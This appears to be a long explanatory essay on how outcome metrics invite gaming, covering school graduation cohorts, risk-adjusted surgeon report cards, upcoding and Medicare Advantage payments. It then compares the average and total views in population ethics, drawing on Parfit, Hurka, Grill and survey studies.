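Someone has to decide who was eligible. If Q's doctor never refers her, only ten people are on the clinic's list. Their average is 0.953 if the clinic treats P and 0.951 if it leaves the place empty, so the clinic will choose P again. The same happens if Q applies the day after the list closes. The funder could draw up a new list every year, as states do with each entering class, but the clinic would get no credit for helping latecomers until the next list. Adding them as they arrive would give the clinic that credit, but would also give it back some control over who is counted.

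The safest lists depend on something the optimizer can't influence, such as having a heart attack or being born in a particular country, although birth isn't safe either when the optimizer determines who exists. Starting high school is less secure. Of 358 California students whose records the federal auditors sampled, 15 were in the wrong cohort. They had started high school earlier, moved up and then returned to ninth grade, where the state counted them as new. A school could give weak students extra time to graduate by moving them back in the same way.

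Some people in a cohort also can't be traced. In *Missing Persons*, Stallings (2007) describes a year of teaching in North Carolina during which 27 of 126 students left. Fourteen dropped out, seven re-enrolled somewhere, and it was unclear what happened to the other six, so the dropout rate could be anywhere from 11% to 16%. Hall recommends counting missing students as dropouts unless the school can document a transfer. This gives schools a reason to trace them, but it will make a school look worse than it is if many of its families move without leaving an address.

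Intention-to-treat can't correct for selection that happened before assignment. Some drug trials begin with a *run-in*, in which everyone takes the drug and researchers then randomize only those who tolerate it. If 30 out of 100 people drop out with side effects during the run-in, the trial can measure the drug's effect only on people like the other 70. The job-training experiment had a similar limit because it randomized only applicants the centres had already accepted. If a dictation app has already lost most of its B speakers, it can't assign the ones who left to a better version.

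A fixed list also doesn't make two schools comparable. In North Carolina's 2026 figures, 76.8% of students learning English graduated within four years, compared with 90.3% of other students. A school where half the students are learning English could match the state's results for both groups and still have a rate of only about 84%. It could raise that rate by persuading some students who are learning English to start ninth grade somewhere else, before the count begins.

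## Risk adjustment and what it leaves exposed

*Risk adjustment* makes schools with different students easier to compare by judging each school against a prediction for its own students. In North Carolina, a school where half the students are learning English would have a predicted graduation rate of about 84%, so such a school looks average if 84% of its students graduate. It has nothing to gain from persuading some of its English learners to start ninth grade elsewhere.

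Report cards for heart surgeons work the same way. Analysts use past patients' records to fit a model of the risk of death, then add up the predicted risks for a surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths. They divide the observed number of deaths among her patients by that figure, so a ratio below 1 means fewer of them died than the model predicted.

Suppose two surgeons each operate on 200 patients, some with a predicted risk of 1% and others with a predicted risk of 11%.

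| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 1% risk | 180 | 100 |
| Patients at 11% risk | 20 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 4 | 12 |
| Observed deaths | 5 | 9 |
| Raw death rate | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Surgeon A has the lower death rate, but Surgeon B did better with the patients she took on.

### When refusing a patient stops paying

Each extra patient adds their predicted risk to the surgeon's expected deaths and, on average, their true risk to her observed deaths. If the two are equal, the patient neither helps nor hurts her. Risk adjustment is therefore neutral only if the prediction is right on average given everything the surgeon knows about the patient, not just the variables in the model.

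Accepting a patient whose predicted risk is correct does not, on average, change the difference between a surgeon's observed and expected deaths, but it moves their ratio slightly towards 1. For example, if Surgeon B accepts a patient whose true and predicted risks are both 30%, her expected ratio rises from 0.75 to about 0.76.

Now suppose a funder scores the clinic by its number of survivors minus the number a model predicted. If the model correctly gives Q a 0.70 chance of surviving treatment, admitting her doesn't change the clinic's expected score. If the surgeon can see that her chance is really 0.60, admitting her lowers the expected score by 0.10.

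The model could be *calibrated* and still have this problem. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, explains that if a calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. Suppose that half the applicants given a 0.70 chance of survival really have a 0.80 chance and the other half 0.60. The model is right about the group as a whole, but a surgeon who can tell the two halves apart will do better by accepting only the first.

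Even a perfect risk-adjustment model only removes the penalty for admitting Q. The clinic's score is the same whether it admits Q, admits P or leaves the place empty, although Q gains 0.50 from treatment and P gains 0.02. If Q needs longer operations or more nursing, the clinic still has a reason to refuse her, whereas scoring it on a fixed cohort of all eleven people would reward it for admitting her.

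### Reasons to keep selecting

Dranove and colleagues list three reasons why providers might still select patients. One is private information, such as what the surgeon knows about Q. A database may correctly record that two people have diabetes but not that one has a much worse case.

Even if the model is right about the average surgeon, a weak surgeon can have a reason to avoid high-risk patients, because good and bad surgeons may differ more in their results with sick patients than with healthy ones. Suppose she loses 1.2% of her low-risk patients and 16% of her high-risk ones, while the model predicts 1.1% and 13%. With 100 low-risk patients, her expected ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.09, which is hard to tell from average. If she also takes 50 high-risk patients, it rises to 1.21. Avoiding them may be good for the patients if a better surgeon takes them instead. Dranove and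 colleagues cite evidence that sick people are willing to travel further and pay more for high-quality hospitals, which suggests that they have more to gain there.

The third reason is that providers dislike variable results. If an average surgeon operates on ten people who each have a 30% risk of dying, she should expect three deaths, but she has a 15% chance of five or more. An unlucky run could put her at the bottom of the rankings and ruin her reputation, while an equally lucky run would do her much less good. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* makes a similar point about the National Health Service. The trainees' answers suggested that surgeons may get no reward for accepting a complex case but risk being scapegoated or suspended if the patient dies.

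### How well the models predict

Surgeons often believe that the models underestimate the risk of the sickest patients. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, argue that this belief is the root cause of risk aversion and is mostly mistaken. Several of them have ties to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS), which owns the main American model, but the studies they cite are large.

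A study by Hannan and colleagues covers 44,918 bypass patients in New York between 1990 and 1992. Of the 3,281 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 7.5%, 15.88% died, compared with 1.96% of the others. After risk adjustment, the rates were nearly equal, at 2.94% and 3.02%. Half of the hospitals had a lower adjusted death rate when their high-risk patients were included than when they were left out.

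Englum and colleagues tested the STS model on nearly 495,000 bypass patients at 1,002 sites between 2008 and 2010. At the fifth of sites with the riskiest patients, 20% fewer patients died than the model predicted. The researchers also imagined a "nightmare year" in which each hospital treated all its highest-risk patients from a three-year period, and got similar results. Sherwood and colleagues found that at the hospitals with the riskiest stenting patients, 9% fewer patients died than predicted.

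Smaller studies are less reassuring. *Mortality risk prediction in high-risk patients undergoing coronary artery bypass grafting* reports that about 13% of high-risk patients died, while the STS model predicted 2.0% and EuroSCORE II, a European model, predicted 6.6%. *Assessment of EuroSCORE II and STS Score Performance* found that 4.3% of 438 bypass patients at a São Paulo hospital died, while the STS model predicted 1.21% and EuroSCORE II predicted 2.74%. But among the 34 patients EuroSCORE II rated riskiest, it predicted about four deaths and only two occurred. *Validation of EuroSCORE II in atrial fibrillation heart surgery patients* found that deaths among very high-risk patients in Poland were 4% below the prediction. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* reports that EuroSCORE II did poorly for emergency heart surgery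 in the UK.

When more patients die than a model predicts, the model may be wrong or the care may be worse. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* used records of more than 220,000 UK patients and found that the ratio of observed to expected deaths varied markedly between hospitals, whichever model the researchers used. They suggest that the models may miss something about local practices or populations, whereas a report card would present the same variation as differences in quality.

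These studies also can't fully test for private information, because they cover only people who had an operation. If surgeons turn away patients who look worse in person than on paper, the remaining patients will do at least as well as a model predicts. *Short-Term Outcomes of Impella-Supported High-Risk Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in Surgically Ineligible Patients* compared predicted and actual deaths for 791 people whom doctors had evaluated for bypass surgery but who had stenting with a temporary heart pump instead. They died 1.4 times as often as the STS model predicted, which hints that doctors may have seen risks the model missed. But the model predicts deaths after surgery rather than stenting, so the comparison isn't clean.

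For common operations in the places where the models were developed, surgeons seem to distrust the models more than the models' errors warrant. Before New York stopped counting stenting patients in shock, hospitals and doctors often had better ratios for those patients than for others. The new rule removed only 0.25% of stenting cases from the reports in its first three years, but stenting for shock increased. Shahian and colleagues think the change reassured doctors far more than the number of exclusions justified.

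Distrust of risk adjustment is sometimes reasonable. The Massachusetts stenting model originally left out some signs that a patient was close to death, such as being in a coma or needing continuous resuscitation. Among 5,588 patients with shock or a serious type of heart attack, only 96 had one of these signs, but 69.8% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The share of all stenting cases that involved patients in shock fell from 2.28% in 2003 to 1.29% in 2005. Massachusetts then added these signs to the model, and the share rose to 1.7% by 2007. There was no comparison state, so other factors may have contributed to the change.

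### Making patients look sicker

Surgeons can also improve their ratio by exaggerating how ill their patients are, known as *upcoding*. Suppose four of a surgeon's 200 patients are expected to die and four do, giving her a ratio of 1. If she records an extra illness for 40 of these patients, raising each one's predicted risk by 2.5 percentage points, her expected deaths rise to five and her ratio falls to 0.8, although she has treated the same people in the same way.

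Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that recorded illness among New York's bypass patients had risen sharply after the state began collecting data for its report cards.

| Recorded condition | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

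A sevenfold rise in kidney failure over two years is hard to explain by sicker patients alone. Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed some definitions and corrected under-recording in 1989, and that the figures then stabilized. Those changes may explain part of the rise, but New York's auditors later found some exaggerated illnesses, and some hospitals had submitted data that omitted patients who died.

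Upcoding also harms surgeons who keep honest records. If hospitals label fairly healthy people as having kidney failure, a smaller share of patients with that label will die, and analysts who refit the model will give the label less weight. A surgeon whose patients really have kidney failure then gets too little credit for treating them.

Adding facts to a risk model leaves providers with less private information but gives them more to exaggerate. After Massachusetts added signs of imminent death to its model, experts checked 128 cases from 2009 in which hospitals had reported such a sign, and accepted only 91.

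### Selection and coding in Medicare Advantage

Risk adjustment also affects how much the US government pays Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which had about 34.9 million members in 2025. For each member, a plan gets a base amount multiplied by a risk score that depends on facts such as age and diagnoses. The plan makes money on a member whose care costs less than this payment, so it can profit by attracting members who cost less than their scores predict or by raising the scores.

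KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of Mr. Smith, a 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure. His plan would get $12,000 a year for a member with a risk score of 1, but his score is 0.912, so it gets $10,943. If the plan searches his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, his score rises to 1.076 and the payment rises 18% to $12,911. The diagnosis may well be correct, but the plan can still be overpaid, because the government estimates the cost of each condition from traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis.

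MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection adds $57 billion and extra coding adds $22 billion. These exceed the total because the plans would otherwise cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. The Congressional Budget Office similarly estimates that federal spending on a person rises by about 15% when they switch to Medicare Advantage, and that coding adds about 4% to costs, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026).

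Selection can be this large because spending varies so much among people with the same risk score. The USC Schaeffer Center compared people in traditional Medicare who had the same score. In 2019, those with unusually low spending were twice as likely to switch to Medicare Advantage as those in the middle, and those with unusually high spending were less likely to switch. Whatever the reason for this pattern, the scores don't meet the neutrality condition.

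The government has had more success with coding. By law, it reduces every plan's risk scores by at least 5.9%. Between 2024 and 2026, it also phased in a new model that treats some conditions that plans recorded unusually often differently. KFF reports that the effect of coding on payments, after the standard reduction, fell from 10% in 2022 to 4% in 2026. Staff at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimate that the new model would have cut the 2022 figure to between 1.5% and 2%. KFF considers that estimate consistent with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because coding tends to increase over time. The effect of selection has stayed between 9% and 11%.

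A uniform reduction is the same for plans that code carefully and plans that code aggressively. In 2024, eight organizations had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was below the standard reduction. The reduction therefore left some plans underpaid for their members' illnesses and others still overpaid. KFF describes a proposal to make larger reductions for plans with a history of heavier coding.

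From 2027, CMS will generally ignore diagnoses that a plan adds from medical records without linking them to a visit, with an exception for some people who switch. CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. But unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of those that plans added from medical records in 2022, and insurers may respond by linking more of them to visits. Some plans have also reported illnesses that auditors couldn't support. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports that federal audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

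KFF also describes *two-sided reinsurance*, in which the government would give plans extra money for members with extremely high, unexpected costs and collect money from plans whose members cost much less than predicted. This would reduce the profit from attracting low-cost members and the risk from accepting high-cost ones, even if the risk scores didn't improve.

### Other ways to report results

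Many doctors want report cards to exclude extremely high-risk patients, as New York did with patients in shock. Exclusion removes the penalty for treating these patients, but if the model already overestimates their risk, it also takes credit away from hospitals that treat them well. The few excluded patients also account for many of the deaths, so the death rate among the rest may be too low to distinguish good doctors from bad ones. Hannan points out that in New York the rate was only 0.65% in 2011 among stenting patients who were stable and had not just had a heart attack.

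Hospitals may also try to exclude patients from their results who don't qualify for exclusion. In 2009 Massachusetts let hospitals request exclusions for exceptionally risky stenting cases, and experts accepted only 7 of 26. Shahian and colleagues would limit exclusions to a tiny fraction of cases and check every exclusion. They note that if doctors can define a high-risk group clearly enough to exclude it, analysts can often put the same facts into the risk model instead.

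Reporting deaths by hospital instead of by surgeon mainly reduces the fear of bad luck. If a surgeon has two expected deaths and four of her patients die, her ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2. At a hospital with 20 expected deaths, the same two extra deaths raise the ratio only to 1.1. Heart surgery is also a team effort, and most improvements in care take place at hospitals. But a hospital's figures can hide a bad surgeon, and the hospital still gains if its surgeons refuse patients who are sicker than they look on paper.

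Reporting by condition does more to remove the incentive to refuse patients, because it counts everyone with, say, a heart attack, whether or not they have a procedure. Pennsylvania later published a report card of this kind. The clinic's results would include P and Q even if the clinic turned them away. Suppose the model predicts a 0.45 chance of survival for someone like Q, because clinics treat about half of such people. Treating her gives the clinic 0.25 more survivors than predicted, and refusing her gives it 0.25 fewer. The difference of 0.50 equals her benefit from treatment, and it would be the same whatever the model predicted.

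The table shows how much the clinic's score changes if it treats each person instead of refusing them. The last column assumes the surgeon knows that Q has only a 0.60 chance with treatment.

| What the report counts | P | Q, if the model is right | Q, if the surgeon knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients, risk-adjusted | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Treated patients, excluding people like Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
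| Everyone with the condition, risk-adjusted | +0.02 | +0.50 | +0.40 |

Only the last method rewards the clinic for treating Q, and it does so even when the surgeon has information that isn't in the model. Risk adjustment is still useful here for comparing hospitals whose patients arrive with different risks, though hospitals could exaggerate those risks.

The method suits heart attacks because they are fairly easy to identify and have only a few main treatments. Shahian and colleagues warn that many other conditions are harder to define, and that good data often exist only for people who had a procedure. It may also be unfair to hold a surgeon responsible for a patient a cardiologist never referred to her, which is a reason to report results by condition for the whole hospital.

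## The average view in population ethics

Fixed cohorts and reports by condition both need a list of people who exist whatever the clinic does. When a choice affects who is born, nobody can write that list, because each option leads to a different population. The average view and the total view compare whole populations instead.

### The case for averaging

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would judge a society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Suppose one society has 1,000 people with a welfare of 10, and another has 3,000 people with a welfare of 4, where a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Her expected welfare in any society is its average welfare, so she chooses the first. The total view favours the second, because its total welfare is 12,000, compared with 10,000 in the first.

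In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. He thought they would prefer maximizing average welfare to maximizing the total, since a bigger total is no use to them if it comes from adding people and leaving everyone worse off. But Rawls didn't endorse the average view. He argued that people behind the veil have no good reason to assume an equal chance of being anyone and would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, so they would choose his principles of justice instead.

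The argument also assumes that the chooser will exist in whichever society she picks. Suppose instead that she could be any of 10,000 possible people and that never existing counts as 0. She then has a 10% chance of a life at 10 in the first society, worth 1, and a 30% chance of a life at 4 in the second, worth 1.2. She now prefers the second, the one the total view favors, because the 10,000 possible people are in effect a fixed cohort. A defender of the average view can reasonably reply that never existing isn't bad for anyone and so doesn't belong in the lottery, but this doesn't explain why the chooser should be guaranteed a place. The veil strongly supports averaging among people who will exist anyway, when the two views agree, but supports it much less when the choice affects how many people exist.

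The average view's other big attraction is that it avoids what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the *repugnant conclusion*. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, defines this roughly as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low. The total view implies this. Ten billion people with welfare 100 have a total of one trillion, so a little over a trillion people with welfare 1 would be better. On the average view, no number of people with welfare 1 is better than ten billion with welfare 100.

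Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, adds that an average measures how a population is doing as a group. A very high average requires many people to have great lives, whereas a huge total might mean that everyone is flourishing or only that there are a great many people with poor lives.

Few philosophers argue that we should accept the average view outright, as Pressman (2015) does in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*. Pressman acknowledges a near consensus that the view is absurd, but points out that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications.

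### Does killing unhappy people raise the average?

The average view's implications depend on how we take the average over time. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) distinguishes six versions of the view and complains that critics usually treat it as a single theory. The most important difference is between an average over the living, meaning everyone alive at a given moment, and an average over all lives, meaning the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives.

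Suppose a world only ever contains ten people, all now aged 40 and due to live to 80. Nine get 10 units of welfare every year. The tenth, Dan, gets 6, which still makes his life good. Dan could die painlessly tonight without affecting anyone else.

| | Dan lives to 80 | Dan dies at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the living, per year from now on | 9.6 | 10 |
| Dan's lifetime welfare | 480 | 240 |
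| Average over all lives | 768 | 744 |

When Dan dies, the average over the living goes up because he no longer counts, but the average over all lives goes down because he still counts as one of the ten, with a life worth half as much.

Hurka's example makes the problem with averaging over the living look even worse. Almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the happiest people today get 10. One person gets only 900, so the theory requires us to kill him.

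Hurka (1983) later replied on behalf of theories based on averages in *Value and population size*. According to *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a blog post that quotes the reply, Hurka thought that a sensible morality would add separate rules against killing, and that we should test population principles only on increases in population. The post objects that rules against killing don't cover natural deaths. If lightning killed Dan, nobody would have broken a rule, but we wouldn't think the world had improved. The mistake is in the ranking of outcomes, so the better solution is to average over whole lives.

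Death can still raise the average over all lives if a person's remaining years would be bad. If Dan faced 40 years at −2, his lifetime welfare would be 160 if he lived and 240 if he died now, so death would also be better for Dan. Grill finds this result intuitive but notes that it doesn't mean anyone should bring about the death.

Averaging over whole lives has an advantage over the total view here. Suppose there is room for only ten people, and Dan's death would allow a child to be born who would get 10 units a year for 80 years. The total would rise from 7,680 to 8,240, so the total view favours killing Dan and replacing him. The average over all lives would fall from 768 to 749, because Dan's shortened life stays in the calculation. The replacement would need a lifetime welfare above 1,008, much higher than anyone else's, to raise the average.

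This protection works only if we add up the welfare within each life. If we averaged it per year, someone with 40 years at 10 behind her and 40 years at 8 ahead would do better to die now, since living on would lower her yearly average from 10 to 9. Hurka doubts that anyone can justify adding across the years of a life but averaging across people. Adding also awkwardly implies that a long enough life that is barely worth living at any moment is better than a wonderful life of normal length. *Killing and Average Utility* suggests that the value of a life isn't a simple sum of its moments either, which would weaken the complaint that the theory treats people and times differently.

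Some philosophers want the average to reflect particular periods, partly so that it doesn't depend on people who died long ago. This can bring back the reward for early death. Grill imagines two people. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90, and the other either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. If we count each life in every year it lasts and add up the yearly averages, the world counts as 130 units better when the second person dies at 70, because the less happy person is then included in fewer years. Grill therefore counts each life only in the year it begins, which an early death doesn't change.

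Hurka pointed out that adding up averages also leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which a longer time, rather than a larger population, makes up for lower welfare. Five million years in which everyone has a welfare of 1,000 would be no better than five billion years in which everyone has a welfare of 1. Grill is willing to accept this.

### Creating people

Averaging over all lives removes the reward for killing people but not the reward for controlling who is born. If Dan lives to 80 and an eleventh person is born with a lifetime welfare of 700, or nearly 9 units a year for 80 years, the average falls from 768 to 762. Her life would be much better than Dan's, but her birth is still a loss on the average view. Most serious objections to the view concern cases like this.

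Parfit's objection begins with a population in agony. Suppose ten people have lives at −100, and we can add an eleventh at −90. The average rises to −99.1, so on the average view the world has improved, although nobody is better off and another person is suffering terribly. The objection depends on two assumptions, that a life of agony is bad for the person who lives it and that adding something bad that helps nobody can't make the world better. Nobody is likely to dispute the first, so a defender would have to say that the extra suffering is worth it because average pain is slightly lower, which is very hard to believe.

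Grill doesn't defend this result. He thinks that lives with negative welfare always make things worse in themselves, and that we should average only over future people whose lives are good. We then need a way to combine the welfare of the two groups. Suppose we subtract the total suffering in the bad lives from the average welfare of the good ones. A world with 1,000 lives at 10 and one at −5 scores 10 − 5 = 5. A world ten times as big, with the same mix of lives, scores 10 − 50 = −40, so a good world can become a bad one just by getting bigger. Grill leaves it to future work to find a better combination.

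On the average view, adding a miserable life can also be better than adding good ones, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the *sadistic conclusion*. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to 9.985, while adding 100 people at 8 lowers it to 9.818, so adding the miserable life is better on this view. Adding as few as eight people at 8 would also be worse than adding the miserable life.

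Armstrong (2019), in *Example population ethics*, argues that the name is unfair because both outcomes are bad under the theory, and one is just less bad than the other. Armstrong was discussing a different theory, but the point also applies to the average view, under which adding the person at −5 is bad because it lowers the average. But this defence works only if adding 100 people with good lives is also bad, which is the claim critics find hardest to accept.

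Critics can argue against the average view directly. The original 1,000 people are as well off as before, and the 100 new people have lives worth living. It seems that adding people can't make the world worse if it harms nobody and everyone added has a life worth living. Greaves calls this the *mere addition principle* and reports that many people are willing to give it up on reflection, though she finds it puzzling how they could be right.

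A commenter on *Killing and Average Utility* describes an even harder case, in which people discover that they can improve their own lives by creating simulated people who would live for only about 20 years but would be glad to exist. Everyone is in favour until an average utilitarian tells them to stop. If the welfare of each of the 1,000 original people rose from 10 to 10.1 and the 100 simulated people each had a welfare of 8, the average would fall from 10 to 9.91, so the average view would forbid something that everyone involved welcomes.

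The post's author replies that we can have reasons that don't come from what is good for each person, such as concern for the overall shape of the world. An extra chapter can be good in itself and still spoil a novel, so adding a good thing can make a whole worse. But a chapter has no stake in being included, while the new people would be glad to be alive. The author gives the average some weight alongside other values, and so isn't a full average utilitarian.

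Grill thinks it matters whether people already exist. It would be odd if his own life became less valuable because he had more happy brothers. But if we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, then learn that twice as many people will be alive that year as we expected, Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is worth only half as much. Readers who don't share this intuition have little reason to accept what the average view implies about the 100 new people.

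The average view also ignores population size, so it ranks one person at 11 above 1,000 people, or ten billion, at 10. Grill imagines a world with only one person at a time, who lives happily alone and clones herself on her deathbed. He suggests that we may dislike this world because it lacks culture and diversity, which are valuable apart from anyone's welfare. To test this, he proposes imagining that we add exact copies of existing people, who bring more welfare but no more variety. If the copies seem to add little value, perhaps we dislike the one-person world for its lack of variety.

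### What the total view has to accept

The total view avoids these problems but has others. The table starts with 1,000 people at 10 and shows how each change affects the average and the total.

| Change | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 |
| Add one person at −5 | 9.985 | 9,995 |
| Add 100 people at 8 | 9.818 | 10,800 |
| Add 100 people at 8 and raise everyone else to 10.1 | 9.909 | 10,900 |
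| Have one person at 11 instead | 11 | 11 |
| Have a million people at 0.02 instead | 0.02 | 20,000 |

On the total view, adding a miserable life is always bad and adding a good one is always good. But it ranks the million people at 0.02, whose lives are barely worth living, above the 1,000 people at 10. It would also rank a world with 1,000 people in agony at −100 above the 1,000 people at 10, if that world also contained six million people at 0.02, since the total would again be 20,000.

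Supporters of the total view often say that we can't trust our intuitions about the repugnant conclusion, because nobody can imagine so many people. They also say that a life barely worth living may be better than it sounds, and Grill mentions the suggestion that most of us already have lives like that. These replies have some force. Supporters of the average view have no equivalent reply about the people in agony, because that case needs only eleven people and their lives are plainly terrible. The case is therefore a more serious problem for the average view than the repugnant conclusion is for the total view.

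One compromise between the average and total views is for extra people to matter less as the population grows. Hurka prefers a principle of this kind to both. Greaves describes a version that multiplies the average by a number that rises with the size of the population but gradually levels off. For example, the number could be N/(N + 1,000), where N is the number of people. Adding 100 people at 8 to 1,000 people at 10 then raises the score from 5.00 to 5.14, but adding 100,000 people at 8 to a million at 10 lowers it from 9.99 to 9.81. A population at 0.02 can never score more than 0.02, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. But in a large population it behaves much like the average view, and it still implies the sadistic conclusion.

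Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, apply variable-value theories to plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well off they will be. They find that anyone who rejects the total view because its conclusions are repugnant should find the conclusions of these theories repugnant too. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* also argues that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on the average view or the total view.

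Another approach is to set a *critical level*, the welfare a new life must exceed to count as an improvement, and subtract it from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 2, adding people at 0.02 makes a world worse. But adding ten people at 1 lowers the score by 10, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 7, so this approach also leads to the sadistic conclusion. A lower critical level makes that problem milder, but then a vast population with lives slightly above that level, and so not much better than barely worth living, can score higher than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

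Greaves explains that philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations, however ingenious, can satisfy every condition on certain lists of appealing ones. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) likewise argue that we can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by giving up something else. Every theory therefore has some implausible results, as Pressman says, but some are worse than others.

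### What people say in surveys

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 people. Four of the experiments tested whether people care about averages or totals. The researchers told participants to assume that the imaginary civilizations had plenty of room and resources.

People care about totals to some extent. When everyone in both civilizations was equally happy, which should make them equally good on the average view, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000. They preferred ten million to one million less strongly, and they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Some may have worried about crowding despite the instructions. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilization in every comparison.

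Participants also care about average happiness. Given a choice between 4,000 people with a happiness level of 60 and 6,000 people at 40, on a scale from −100 to 100, they clearly preferred the smaller, happier group, although total happiness was the same in both. Only 47% realized that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the questions about the arithmetic correctly showed the same preference.

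In another experiment the two principles conflicted. Participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with a larger, less happy population. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to go with their gut reaction and others to think hard. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is definitely better) to 7 (the larger one is definitely better), where 4 means they are equally good.

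| Larger population | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| One million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| One billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small fall in the average, but not a large one, in return for many more people. Once the average was down to 50, increasing the population from 100,000 to a billion made hardly any difference. Reflection moved people slightly towards the total view. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may focus on averages partly because it is easier to compare 100 with 50 than to multiply each by the number of people.

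Caviola and colleagues tested a version of Parfit's objection by asking participants to compare a civilization of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second, even though it contained twice as many people in extreme misery. Yet when asked in general terms about adding new unhappy people who are less unhappy than the rest, they said it would be bad. They may have treated the first question as a comparison of two separate societies and not noticed that the larger was the smaller with more suffering people added. Their preference is weak support for the average view, since many of them rejected the principle behind it when they saw it stated plainly.

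Reinstein, of The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published research, calls the work a strong start but wants to see it repeated in other countries and with different wording. His search found no follow-up studies. One reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), praises the experiments' design but thinks their utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing. The reviewer also worries that some participants answered more or less at random, and that excluding people who rejected the researchers' assumptions removed some who had good reasons to object.

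The reviewer also points out that the average of many different moral views may not be anyone's view. After reflection, participants gave 100,000 people at 70 an average score of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, which is close to indifference. The standard deviation was 2.17, so many of them must have strongly preferred one population or the other.

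## How past and distant lives change what the average recommends

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. The child would have a lifetime welfare of 8, and the birth wouldn't affect anyone else's welfare. On the average view, the birth improves the world only if the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives is below 8. Say the best estimate of that average is 7.99. Archaeologists then discover that the ancient Egyptians lived better than anyone had thought, which raises the estimate to 8.01. On the average view, the couple should now conclude that having the child would make the world worse, though nothing about their own lives or the child's has changed.

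Philosophers call this the *Egyptology objection*. Tarsney and colleagues credit Jeff McMahan with raising it in 1981 and Derek Parfit with adding the example of the Egyptians in 1984. Grill quotes Parfit's complaint that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

How well the Egyptians lived can change what the average view recommends only when the choice affects how many people exist. If the couple already had the child and were choosing a school, the same school would give both the higher average and the higher total, however well the Egyptians had lived. On the total view, the Egyptians make no difference even when the number of people varies, because their lives add the same amount to the total whatever the couple choose.

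On the average view, the Egyptians' lives help determine whether the birth counts as good or bad, even though one child hardly changes the average of so many lives. A supporter might reply that such a small effect doesn't matter, but nothing else the couple could do would change the average much either.

### When the background is large

The Egyptians belong to the *background population*, the beings whose existence and welfare a decision-maker can't change but whom the average still includes. Suppose B background lives have an average welfare of A, and a choice adds n people with an average of w. The overall average is then:

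(B × A + n × w) / (B + n) = A + n × (w − A) / (B + n)

If B is much larger than n, dividing by B + n is almost the same as dividing by B. Since B is the same for every option, the option with the highest n × (w − A) will usually have the highest average. A critical-level view scores new people by the same formula, with A as the critical level.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that whenever this critical-level view ranks one option above another, the average view ranks them the same way if the background population is large enough. They prove the same for compromises between the average and total views, such as Hurka's.

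For example, suppose a planet's resources can support either a million people at 10 or a billion people at 8.

| Background | Average with a million at 10 | Average with a billion at 8 | Better on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | The million |
| 100 billion lives at 5 | 5.00005 | 5.03 | The billion |
| 100 billion lives at 9 | 9.00001 | 8.99 | The million |

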